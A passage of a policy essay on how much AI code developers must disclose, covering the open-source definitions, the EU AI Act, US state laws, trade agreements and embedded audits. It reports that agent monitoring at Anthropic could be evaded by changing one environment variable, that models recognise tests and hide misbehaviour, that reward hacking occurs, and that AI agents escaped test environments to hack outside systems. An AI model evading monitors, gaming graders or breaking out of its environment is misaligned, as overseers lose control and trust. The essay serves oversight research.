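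The word "used" makes this much stricter than the transparency index's indicator, which accepts representative code. A clean rewrite wouldn't qualify, even if it trained a good model. The guessing grader wouldn't qualify either if the developer kept the penalty for wrong answers secret, because the penalty is a setting. The definition is less clear when the grader is itself a model. It doesn't mention a judge model's weights or instructions, but it requires the code to be a "full specification" of how the training was done, and a developer that withheld the judge's instructions could hardly claim to have provided one.

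The phrase "and run" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it would require DeepSeek to publish the internal engine behind its own service, but on a looser reading any complete program that runs the weights is enough. The initiative describes a model as its architecture, parameters and inference code "for running the model", which favours the looser reading for someone who releases only a model.

The definition of open-source AI requires training code, although the definition of open-source software doesn't require a compiler. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that compilers are standardised and training code isn't, so a programmer can replace a missing compiler but not a missing training program. Volunteers who helped draft the AI definition also thought that code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than access to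 the data.

The volunteers tried the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable terms or both. The initiative stresses that these results aren't certifications. It reviews licences, not AI systems, so it doesn't check whether the published code is the code the developer used.

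### The objection about secret data

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible" because it allows "secret training data and mechanisms". Schneier counts training data as a neural network's source code, so he thinks a system with hidden data should have another name, such as "open weights".

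Stefano Maffulli, then the initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that a developer must release the weights, all the code used to build the system, and all the data it can legally share. Maffulli is right about the mechanisms, at least on paper, because a secret training program would violate the code requirement. But some data can stay secret, as Schneier says. A developer that trains on hospital records has to describe where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them, but doesn't have to release them.

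Maffulli's summary is also stricter than the definition's text. The text requires a description of all the data, a list of the public data, and a list of data available from third parties, including for a fee. It doesn't plainly require a company to release a dataset that it made itself and could legally share. But in its answers to questions, the initiative counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form, so a company that withheld such a dataset would be going against the initiative's stated intention.

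The initiative defends the exception by pointing to medicine, where privacy law often prevents sharing data. With the code and a good description, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and train its own version of the model. Schneier accepted that the initiative "has a point" here. The exception is harder to defend for a general chatbot trained mostly on web pages. One commenter noted that some developers may have gathered their data by dubious methods, which a "skilled person" rebuilding the system would have to repeat.

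Missing data also weakens the code requirement, because an outsider can replay a training step only with the data from that step. A developer that legitimately withholds part of its data can therefore publish training code that differs from the code it used, and outsiders may be unable to rerun the steps that could expose the difference.

### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes by which of 17 components they include. Class III, Open Model, is the lowest, Class II, Open Tooling, adds most of the code, and Class I, Open Science, adds the data and the code that prepared it. To qualify for a class, a developer must release every component required for that class and the classes below it.

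| | Open Source AI Definition | Class III | Class II | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data-processing code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Detailed information | Summary | Summary | The datasets |

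A release can reach Class II and still fail the Open Source AI Definition, because Class II doesn't require the code used to filter the training data. A medical model trained on confidential records could satisfy the definition but couldn't reach Class I.

The framework is unusual in setting a practical test for inference code, which must include everything needed to "fully replicate the benchmark results". This requires the released code to match the internal code only on benchmark results. Rerunning the benchmarks would reveal a chat template that lowers scores, but not the omission of a system prompt that makes a commercial chatbot flatter its users, if the developer ran the benchmarks without that prompt.

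The training code must include any fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning code, and any other code that changes the weights. Class I also requires developers to publish the training logs, which Class II only recommends. Developers classify their own releases with an online tool and get a badge to display. No central authority checks these classifications, though anyone can file a dispute, and the main penalty for a false claim is a damaged reputation.

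The Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework's lowest class, Class III, both require a developer to release the model's weights. A company that published all its code but kept its weights closed would meet neither standard.

### What counts as open source in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives some open-source models an exemption. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, as amended up to July 2026, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The conditions don't include releasing training or inference code.

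The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these conditions. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The main points are:

- **Licence.** Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have had such a limit, at 700 million monthly users. A developer may restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.
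- **Money.** The developer can't charge for access or offer the model only on its own website with advertisements. It can sell optional support.
- **Usage information.** The developer has to describe what the model can do, its limitations, and the technical means for building it into other systems, such as instructions, tools and, where applicable, configuration.

The last condition comes closest to requiring code. A developer might meet it by publishing an inference program, but clear instructions for running the model on vLLM would probably be enough. Its purpose is to help people use the model, so any released code need not match the developer's internal code.

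A developer that qualifies doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A qualifying developer based outside the EU also doesn't need a representative there. All qualifying developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content because, the Commission explains, an open-source release may reveal little about either.

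Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the training methods, the main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". A closed-weight developer that rewarded engagement should therefore describe this to regulators if they ask for the documentation. Under the exemption, a developer could publish the weights, say nothing about the grader, and have no such document to hand over. It is hard to tell from weights what a developer rewarded, although the Act's drafters treated public weights as a sign of high transparency.

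The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations,

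counting 15 trillion tokens for the earlier version and 2 trillion for the update. That is about 70% of the threshold. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations would be 50 times above it. Its developer would have to write the documentation, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights were public. None of these duties includes publishing code.

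### The Commission's power to see source code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is following the law if written answers have proved insufficient, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

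The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluation that needed code would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office consults the board of national representatives. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
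2. The Commission issues a decision that gives its reasons, names the components it wants to see, and sets a deadline.
3. The developer provides access, which can extend to source code, weights and the machines that host the model. Inspectors can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it.
4. Commission staff or independent experts carry out the evaluation. When choosing an expert, the Commission considers any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

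The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the inspectors' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which files the inspectors opened and guess what they suspected.

This goes much further than a public code release. An inspector with an employee's access could read the graders and their settings, look through the history of changes, and compare the files with the programs on the servers. The inspector could find the hidden engagement grader from the earlier example just by looking in the right folder. The public wouldn't see the code, because the Commission has to protect business secrets.

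The Commission may request whatever it needs to assess compliance, and some of a developer's duties concern training, such as documenting the training process. If the Commission doubted that documentation, it would have a good case for seeing the training code. The developer might argue that "source code" means the code of the finished model and excludes the programs that trained it. The regulation gives this argument some support, because it refers to elements "of the general-purpose AI model".

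Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first used its new powers later that month, to request information from developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

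In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. There is no public report that the Commission has requested source code in this or any other case. Written questions are the natural first step, so the lack of a reported request isn't evidence that the Commission doesn't intend to use its power to request code.

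National authorities have a narrower power over high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 74* page lists two conditions for access to a system's source code. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests based on the developer's data and documents must have failed to settle the question. These authorities get full access to training data without having to meet either condition. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask for code without first trying other methods.

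The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left these provisions on code unchanged. But it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). National authorities will therefore have little reason to request code before then.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the time it releases such a model, a developer must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of those assessments for each new model.

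None of these disclosures has to include code, so a company could describe in two paragraphs how it tests whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, without publishing the program that runs the test. The company may also remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

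SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the larger companies, about whether they follow their frameworks. This rule could occasionally cover claims about code. If a company published a data filter and falsely told the public that it had used the filter to keep weapons knowledge out of a model, the state could argue that the company had misled people about a catastrophic risk. The rule probably wouldn't cover a false claim to have published every grader for a chatbot's tone, though consumer-protection law might.

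New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, won't require developers to publish code either. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may well need to read code to confirm, for example, that a company ran a safety test on the version it released. This access would be only for the audit, and it wouldn't make the training code public or necessarily cover all of it.

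### Trade agreements that protect source code

A law requiring all AI companies to publish their code could conflict with trade law. Since about 2018, several trade agreements have limited when countries can demand source code from each other's companies. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from making foreign firms hand over valuable software as a condition of entering a market, because a local competitor might end up with it.

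Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars a member from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. If Canada banned the sale of AI models whose training code wasn't published, the United States would have grounds to object on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic. Canada could still apply the rule to Canadian companies, because the article protects only companies from other member countries.

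The exception lets regulators and courts require a company to keep its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore ask to see OpenAI's graders while investigating a complaint that a chatbot manipulates children. The regulator would have a weaker case for making every developer file its code routinely, although it could argue that each filing was part of an examination.

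| Agreement | What it protects | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Specific investigations and court cases |
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, excluding critical infrastructure | Commercial contracts; orders to modify code so that it complies with the law |
| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | Source code in general | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |

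General exceptions, such as those for national security, also apply. The clauses probably don't protect weights, which aren't source code in the usual sense, but negotiators wrote the clauses before this question mattered much. It is also unclear how the clauses apply to a chatbot that runs on servers abroad, since the customer never receives the software.

These agreements are a small obstacle to the rules now in force. The EU has no trade agreement with the United States containing such a clause, so the Commission can request code from American developers without breaching one. To request code from a British developer, it would have to rely on an exception, most likely the one for online safety. Support for the clauses has also weakened. In October 2023 the US government stopped backing one in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to decide how to regulate large technology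 companies. In July 2024 many of the negotiating countries settled on a text that left source code out. None of the agreements prevents a developer from publishing its code voluntarily.

### Who must show code, and to whom

| Rule | Who it applies to | Code they must show | Who sees it | Must it be the code actually used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Developers who want to meet the definition | Complete training, data-processing and inference code, with settings | Everyone | Yes, but nobody certifies it |
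| Model Openness Framework, Class II | Developers who want the badge | Training, inference and evaluation code | Everyone | Inference code must reproduce the benchmark results; developers vouch for the rest |
| Transparency index, 2025 | Companies that want the point | Code to train and run the model | Everyone | No |
| EU open-source exemption | Developers who want less paperwork | None | – | – |
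| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models, if the Commission asks | Whatever source code the evaluation needs | The Commission and its experts | Yes in practice, since access can include the live servers |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Developers of high-risk systems, as a last resort | The system's source code | National authorities | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | – | – |
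| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | None to publish; an audit may involve some | Possibly the auditor | An audit of the company's practices would need the real code |

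## What closed-weight developers should be asked to publish

Closed-weight developers mostly decide which of their code the public sees. Any requirement to publish more needs to specify which code it covers, because a chatbot's system prompt and the code that trained it differ greatly in what they reveal and in what the developer loses by publishing them.

### What these companies already publish

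OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their command-line programming assistants, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These client tools run on the user's computer, send requests to a closed model and carry out the actions in its responses. Anyone can read the code to see when a tool needs the user's permission to run a command and what instructions it adds to the user's request. Users have good reason to care, since xAI's programming tool turned out to be able to upload whole folders of users' files. But the code doesn't show how the company trained the model, which stays on the company's servers.

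Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma report in *Untangling AI Openness* that Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' system prompts, while OpenAI and Google treat theirs as proprietary. One of their examples is Grok, xAI's chatbot. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's prompt to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anyone who read the new prompt could identify that sentence as the likely cause, but not why it had such a strong effect, because that depended on the weights.

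Some evaluation code is public too. OpenAI released datasets and reference code for measuring whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour, so that other developers can report comparable results. Outsiders can't repeat all of the tests, because some use private or restricted data.

All of this code helps people use or test a finished model. Requiring closed-weight developers to publish their training code would go far beyond what they publish now.

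### The case for requiring publication

Supporters of such a rule can argue that developers whose products affect huge numbers of people owe outsiders the means to check their claims, and that outsiders need the code to check some of those claims.

Other powerful industries meet a similar obligation by letting inspectors in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, gives several examples. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. The inspectors see a lot that the public never does, and few people think the plants should publish all of it.

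Defenders of publication can reply that these inspectors have legal powers and that the companies don't choose them. Few people who examine AI companies are in that position, though the European Commission can now demand source code. Large public effects therefore justify having someone competent and independent check the code, and justify publishing it only if no such person can get access to it.

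There is good evidence that outsiders cannot check some claims. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents working inside the company. Those systems covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could remove the label and avoid monitoring by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from its surroundings). METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer could have queried Claude extensively through the API without finding it.

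Tests of finished models are also becoming less reliable because models can recognise them. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, that such behaviour can increase during training and then no longer be visible by release.

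These findings support giving investigators inside access more than they support publishing code. METR's tester could attack running systems as well as read software. Investigators need checkpoints and samples of the model's reasoning to find behaviour that comes and goes during training, and the training code alone would not provide these.

The argument for releasing code is weakest in its claim that nothing less would work. In 2014, researchers in West Virginia found that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They measured exhaust fumes without seeing the engine software that recognised laboratory tests, and regulators with legal powers then got the explanation. AI evaluators could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, and ask for the code only when the two differ.

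The argument for publication is much stronger for client tools and system prompts. Publishing them has few drawbacks, and an inspector's report is a poor substitute for letting people see for themselves what a program does on their computers.

### Trade secrets and competition

Developers reasonably object that training code contains valuable methods. If a frontier training run costs $1.7 billion, as estimated earlier from IBM's figures, a rival that learns a technique that cuts the computing needed by 20% would save about $340 million on its next run. Small details, like the fixes in *DAPO*, can be valuable too, and a reader could copy those fixes from a few pages of code.

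The code would disclose much more than descriptions of such methods, and the industry regards even the descriptions as sensitive. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, responds to a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. It asks the drafters to remove the disclosure of information that could be a trade secret, such as how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and what happens in "each step or stage" of training.

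It is less clear how long the secrets stay valuable. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average, so rivals were evidently catching up without the code. A three-month lead can still be worth a lot of money, and the estimate doesn't show how much faster rivals would have caught up if they'd had the code. But it does suggest that a developer would lose much less by publishing its training code a year after a model's release than on the first day.

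Publishing code can also hurt the developer without hurting the public. If a smaller company can train a good model more cheaply because it has read OpenAI's code, customers get more choice. Nobel and colleagues think well-chosen openness can reduce the concentration of AI in a few firms, although they warn that large firms can use partial openness to entrench themselves. The public would lose if companies stopped paying for research they couldn't keep to themselves, or if publication helped a careless developer build a dangerous model sooner. Someone who thinks AI development is already too fast has a strong reason to oppose publishing efficient training methods, even if they distrust the companies that keep those methods secret.

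### Misuse and irreversibility

A company can publish more later, but it can't take back what it has already published. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) proposed that developers release weights in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage and using what they learn to decide on the next. The same rule suits code, though releasing code carries different dangers.

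Someone who downloads the weights of a dangerous model can run it the same day, but someone with only the training code still needs data and, for a frontier model, computers that only governments and very large companies can afford. Ordinary criminals would gain little from most training code. A hostile government might gain a lot, but it might also be able to steal the code.

Safeguards are the main exception. If a developer published the filter that blocks questions about making a virus, an attacker could try thousands of wordings on their own computer until one got through, without the developer noticing. Nobel and colleagues describe the same problem with detectors of faked images, which forgers can use to improve their fakes. They also point out that the messaging service Signal, known for publishing its code, keeps its spam filter private.

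Outsiders who read a filter's code could also find and report its flaws, as happens with other security software, but the benefit depends on the developer fixing each flaw before somebody exploits it. A developer could get much of the same benefit by paying vetted testers to attack the filter, then publishing the method and results after fixing the flaws.

### Whether confidential access is an adequate substitute

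The most important objection to publication is that developers would be just as accountable if they showed their code only to a few trusted people. American patent cases already work this way. Charnock and colleagues explain that in these cases the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They can't take copies, and every inspection is logged. If companies can show code to the experts of a rival that is suing them, they can hardly argue that no outsider could safely see it.

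AI developers could also restrict which jobs the readers take afterwards. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strict enough rules of this kind, evaluators might be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join one directly.

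In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. METR visited Anthropic a year later. Tlaie and Farrell also noted that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large online platforms, including access to source code.

OpenAI's experience shows how much the terms of outside access matter. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic, amid public alarm about OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company said outside groups could assess models during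 training as well as before launch, but named no partners and gave no terms of access. OpenAI also published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

The terms came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

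- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

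OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists source code, checkpoints and training data among the things that assessors can see if their work needs them. This is probably the deepest access that OpenAI has offered to outsiders by agreement. It is still much less than an employee has, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the two "not comparable". Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves the staff, may request redactions of confidential material, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that exist only inside the company.

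Transluce won some useful protections. It takes no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers of the public report will at least know where the gaps are.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

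Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years to Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

An on-site evaluator with confidential access can find things that no reader of published code would, because they can attack live systems and question the engineers. Such access can also inform the public, as with a recent outside report, mentioned by NPR, on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which led to calls for regulation. But anyone can read published code, including people the company would never have invited. A confidential review provides comparable accountability only if the developer can't choose a friendly reviewer, withhold the relevant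 files or suppress the result, a standard that OpenAI's pilot doesn't yet meet.

The industry's position is also hard to defend as a whole. The submission in the lobby register asks the EU to drop the expectation that developers give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, and recommends alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). A company can reasonably oppose publication because confidential inspection is safer. But if it also opposes thorough inspection, outsiders can test only the finished product, and those tests wouldn't have exposed the gap in Anthropic's monitoring.

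### Proposals for graded access

Several groups have tried to define how much outsiders should see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Minimal | Minor updates |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
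| AL3 | Full internal access, including further training | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or when a release depends on the result |

The paper also treats time as a form of access. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which left little time to repeat a test that went wrong. The paper recognises that deeper access has risks, because an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's internal dimensions from token probabilities alone.

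*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) looks at the same problem from the security side. The report, which the British defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, rates six kinds of access against seven risks, including stolen weights, stolen passwords and access that someone forgets to revoke. For each risk, it suggests protections and says whether the developer or evaluator should provide them. A developer could use such ratings to justify refusing one kind of access while granting another, and an evaluator could use them to challenge a blanket refusal.

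These scales mainly describe access to a model, but an evaluator who wants to know what the developer rewarded needs the training environments, graders, settings and checkpoints. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* comes closer to covering these. It recommends that evaluators get checkpoints from during training and a random sample of the environments, and argues that a sample gives away little because such data is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. It also recommends continuous access and a detailed public report at least every three months, with the evaluator controlling the text.

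### Five possible duties

A law or a rating scheme could ask closed-weight developers for any of the following:

| Duty | What outsiders would learn | Main costs | Who supports or practises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish full internal code | Methods, graders and workarounds, if the configuration comes with them | Rivals get the methods for good | Ai2 and IFM publish theirs, for open models |
| Publish representative code | The general method | Staff time; readers may mistake it for the real program | The transparency index gives a point for it |
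| Show code to auditors or regulators | Whether particular claims about the real system are true | Staff time, vetting, some risk of leaks | Charnock and colleagues; EU law in part; Anthropic and OpenAI have promised forms of it |
| Publish code for evaluations and safeguards | How the developer tests its models and what it blocks | Models may learn the tests; attackers may study the filters | OpenAI, for some evaluations |
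| Publish client tools and system prompts | What the product tells the model and does on the user's computer | Small | OpenAI and Google for tools, Anthropic and xAI for prompts |

Client tools and system prompts are the easiest things to justify asking developers to publish. Four of the leading companies already publish one or the other, so none of them can plausibly call this ruinous. A developer could leave out a line that would help people get around a safeguard, as long as it marked the gap. Developers should also publish old versions with their dates, so that a user who got a strange answer can check the prompt in use at the time.

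Developers should be asked to publish the code they use for evaluations. When a developer says that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, the number depends on how many times the developer tried each request and what it counted as a refusal. Readers can check both in the code, which reveals very little about how to train a model. The developer should withhold some of the test questions, since later models may otherwise learn the answers in training. It should share safeguard code, including filters and the settings of security systems, only with auditors, because attackers have more to gain from it than most readers do.

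Publishing representative code is worth rewarding in a rating scheme, but requiring it by law would be a poor policy. Representative code can leave out the internal code's mistakes and embarrassing graders, and the main reason for a legal requirement is to check for those.

Requiring developers to publish all their training and inference code would be the most informative option and by far the most expensive. It would make more sense with a delay of a year or two and an exception for safeguards. Even then, readers would need assurance that the published code was the code in use, and only someone with inside access could give it. Since auditors would be needed either way, it makes sense to require access for them first and then see how much publication would add.

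Giving auditors access takes time and money. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of the records used about $400,000 in computing. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it would be too much for a start-up. A duty to provide this access should apply only to the largest developers, as most requirements in the state laws on frontier AI do.

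### Checking a claim about what training rewards

Suppose a closed-weight developer says, "Our training never rewards a model for what it writes in its reasoning." The claim matters because a model scored on its reasoning can learn to hide its shortcuts, as in Google's run with the accidental penalty. A developer can also make the claim honestly and be wrong. Charnock and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic, where an error in the configuration of the reward signal meant that rewards depended partly on the model's private notes in 8% of training episodes. (An episode is one attempt at a task.)

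| Duty | Could an outsider have found Anthropic's error? |
|---|---|
| Full internal code | Possibly, with the exact configuration of that run |
| Representative code | Almost certainly not, since a clean version would follow the intended rule |
| Code shown to auditors | Yes, if they could also see the training records |
| Code for evaluations and safeguards | At most a symptom, such as less candid reasoning |
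| Client tools and system prompts | No |

Another reason published evaluation code would be of little use to the public here is that OpenAI, for example, doesn't show customers its models' raw reasoning, so they couldn't run a test that depends on reading it. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning during its six weeks on site.

An auditor could begin by reading the text that each grader received in a random sample of episodes. If 8% of episodes contain the error, a sample of 36 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, by the same formula as for spot checks of training steps. One person could read that many in a day or two.

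Confirming that something never happened is much harder. If an auditor checks n random episodes and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad episodes is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean episodes, the rate is probably under 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 bad episodes in a run of 10 million. For this particular claim, the auditor could do better by writing a short program to search everything the graders received for passages of the model's reasoning. The program could cover the whole run if the records were complete, but they may not be. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts they examined at OpenAI.

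Even a complete search of the code and records could not verify some other claims, such as a claim that the developer never rewards overconfidence. When Anthropic tested its monitoring of reinforcement learning, one of the tricks the monitoring missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader, itself a model, accepted it. Nobody had written code to reward confidence, so a reader would have found only a grader meant to check whether answers were correct.

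To test this claim, an auditor has to use the grader. They could submit 1,000 wrong answers, each in a hesitant and a confident version. If the grader accepted 2% of the hesitant answers and 10% of the confident ones, training with it would reward overconfidence, whatever the developer intended. The developer could let many more people run this experiment by offering the grader through an API, without publishing its weights or any training code. Some people would use the API to look for answers that fool the grader, so this kind of access would suit graders of honesty or tone better than graders that guard against weapons misuse.

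Apollo Research is about to try something similar with a real claim. One of the four statements it will assess at OpenAI is "Training did not incentivize subversion." The materials for its first stage, as Mowshowitz quotes them, include checkpoints, training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that monitors flagged. Source code isn't listed, though OpenAI's general terms allow for it. Apollo could still make good progress without the code. If subversion attempts became more common between two checkpoints, it could identify the tasks the model had practised in between and test whether those tasks rewarded subversion.

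What the public learns will depend on the reports. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

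Of the five duties, only access for auditors would dependably check a claim about what training rewards, and auditors would need the settings, graders and records as well as the code. The developer should publish the exact claim, the model and version it covers, and a list of the graders with a sentence on what each one rewards. The auditor should publish how many episodes they examined, what they found and which requests the developer refused. Readers could then tell, for example, whether the auditor searched every record and found no case or read only 36 episodes that the developer picked.
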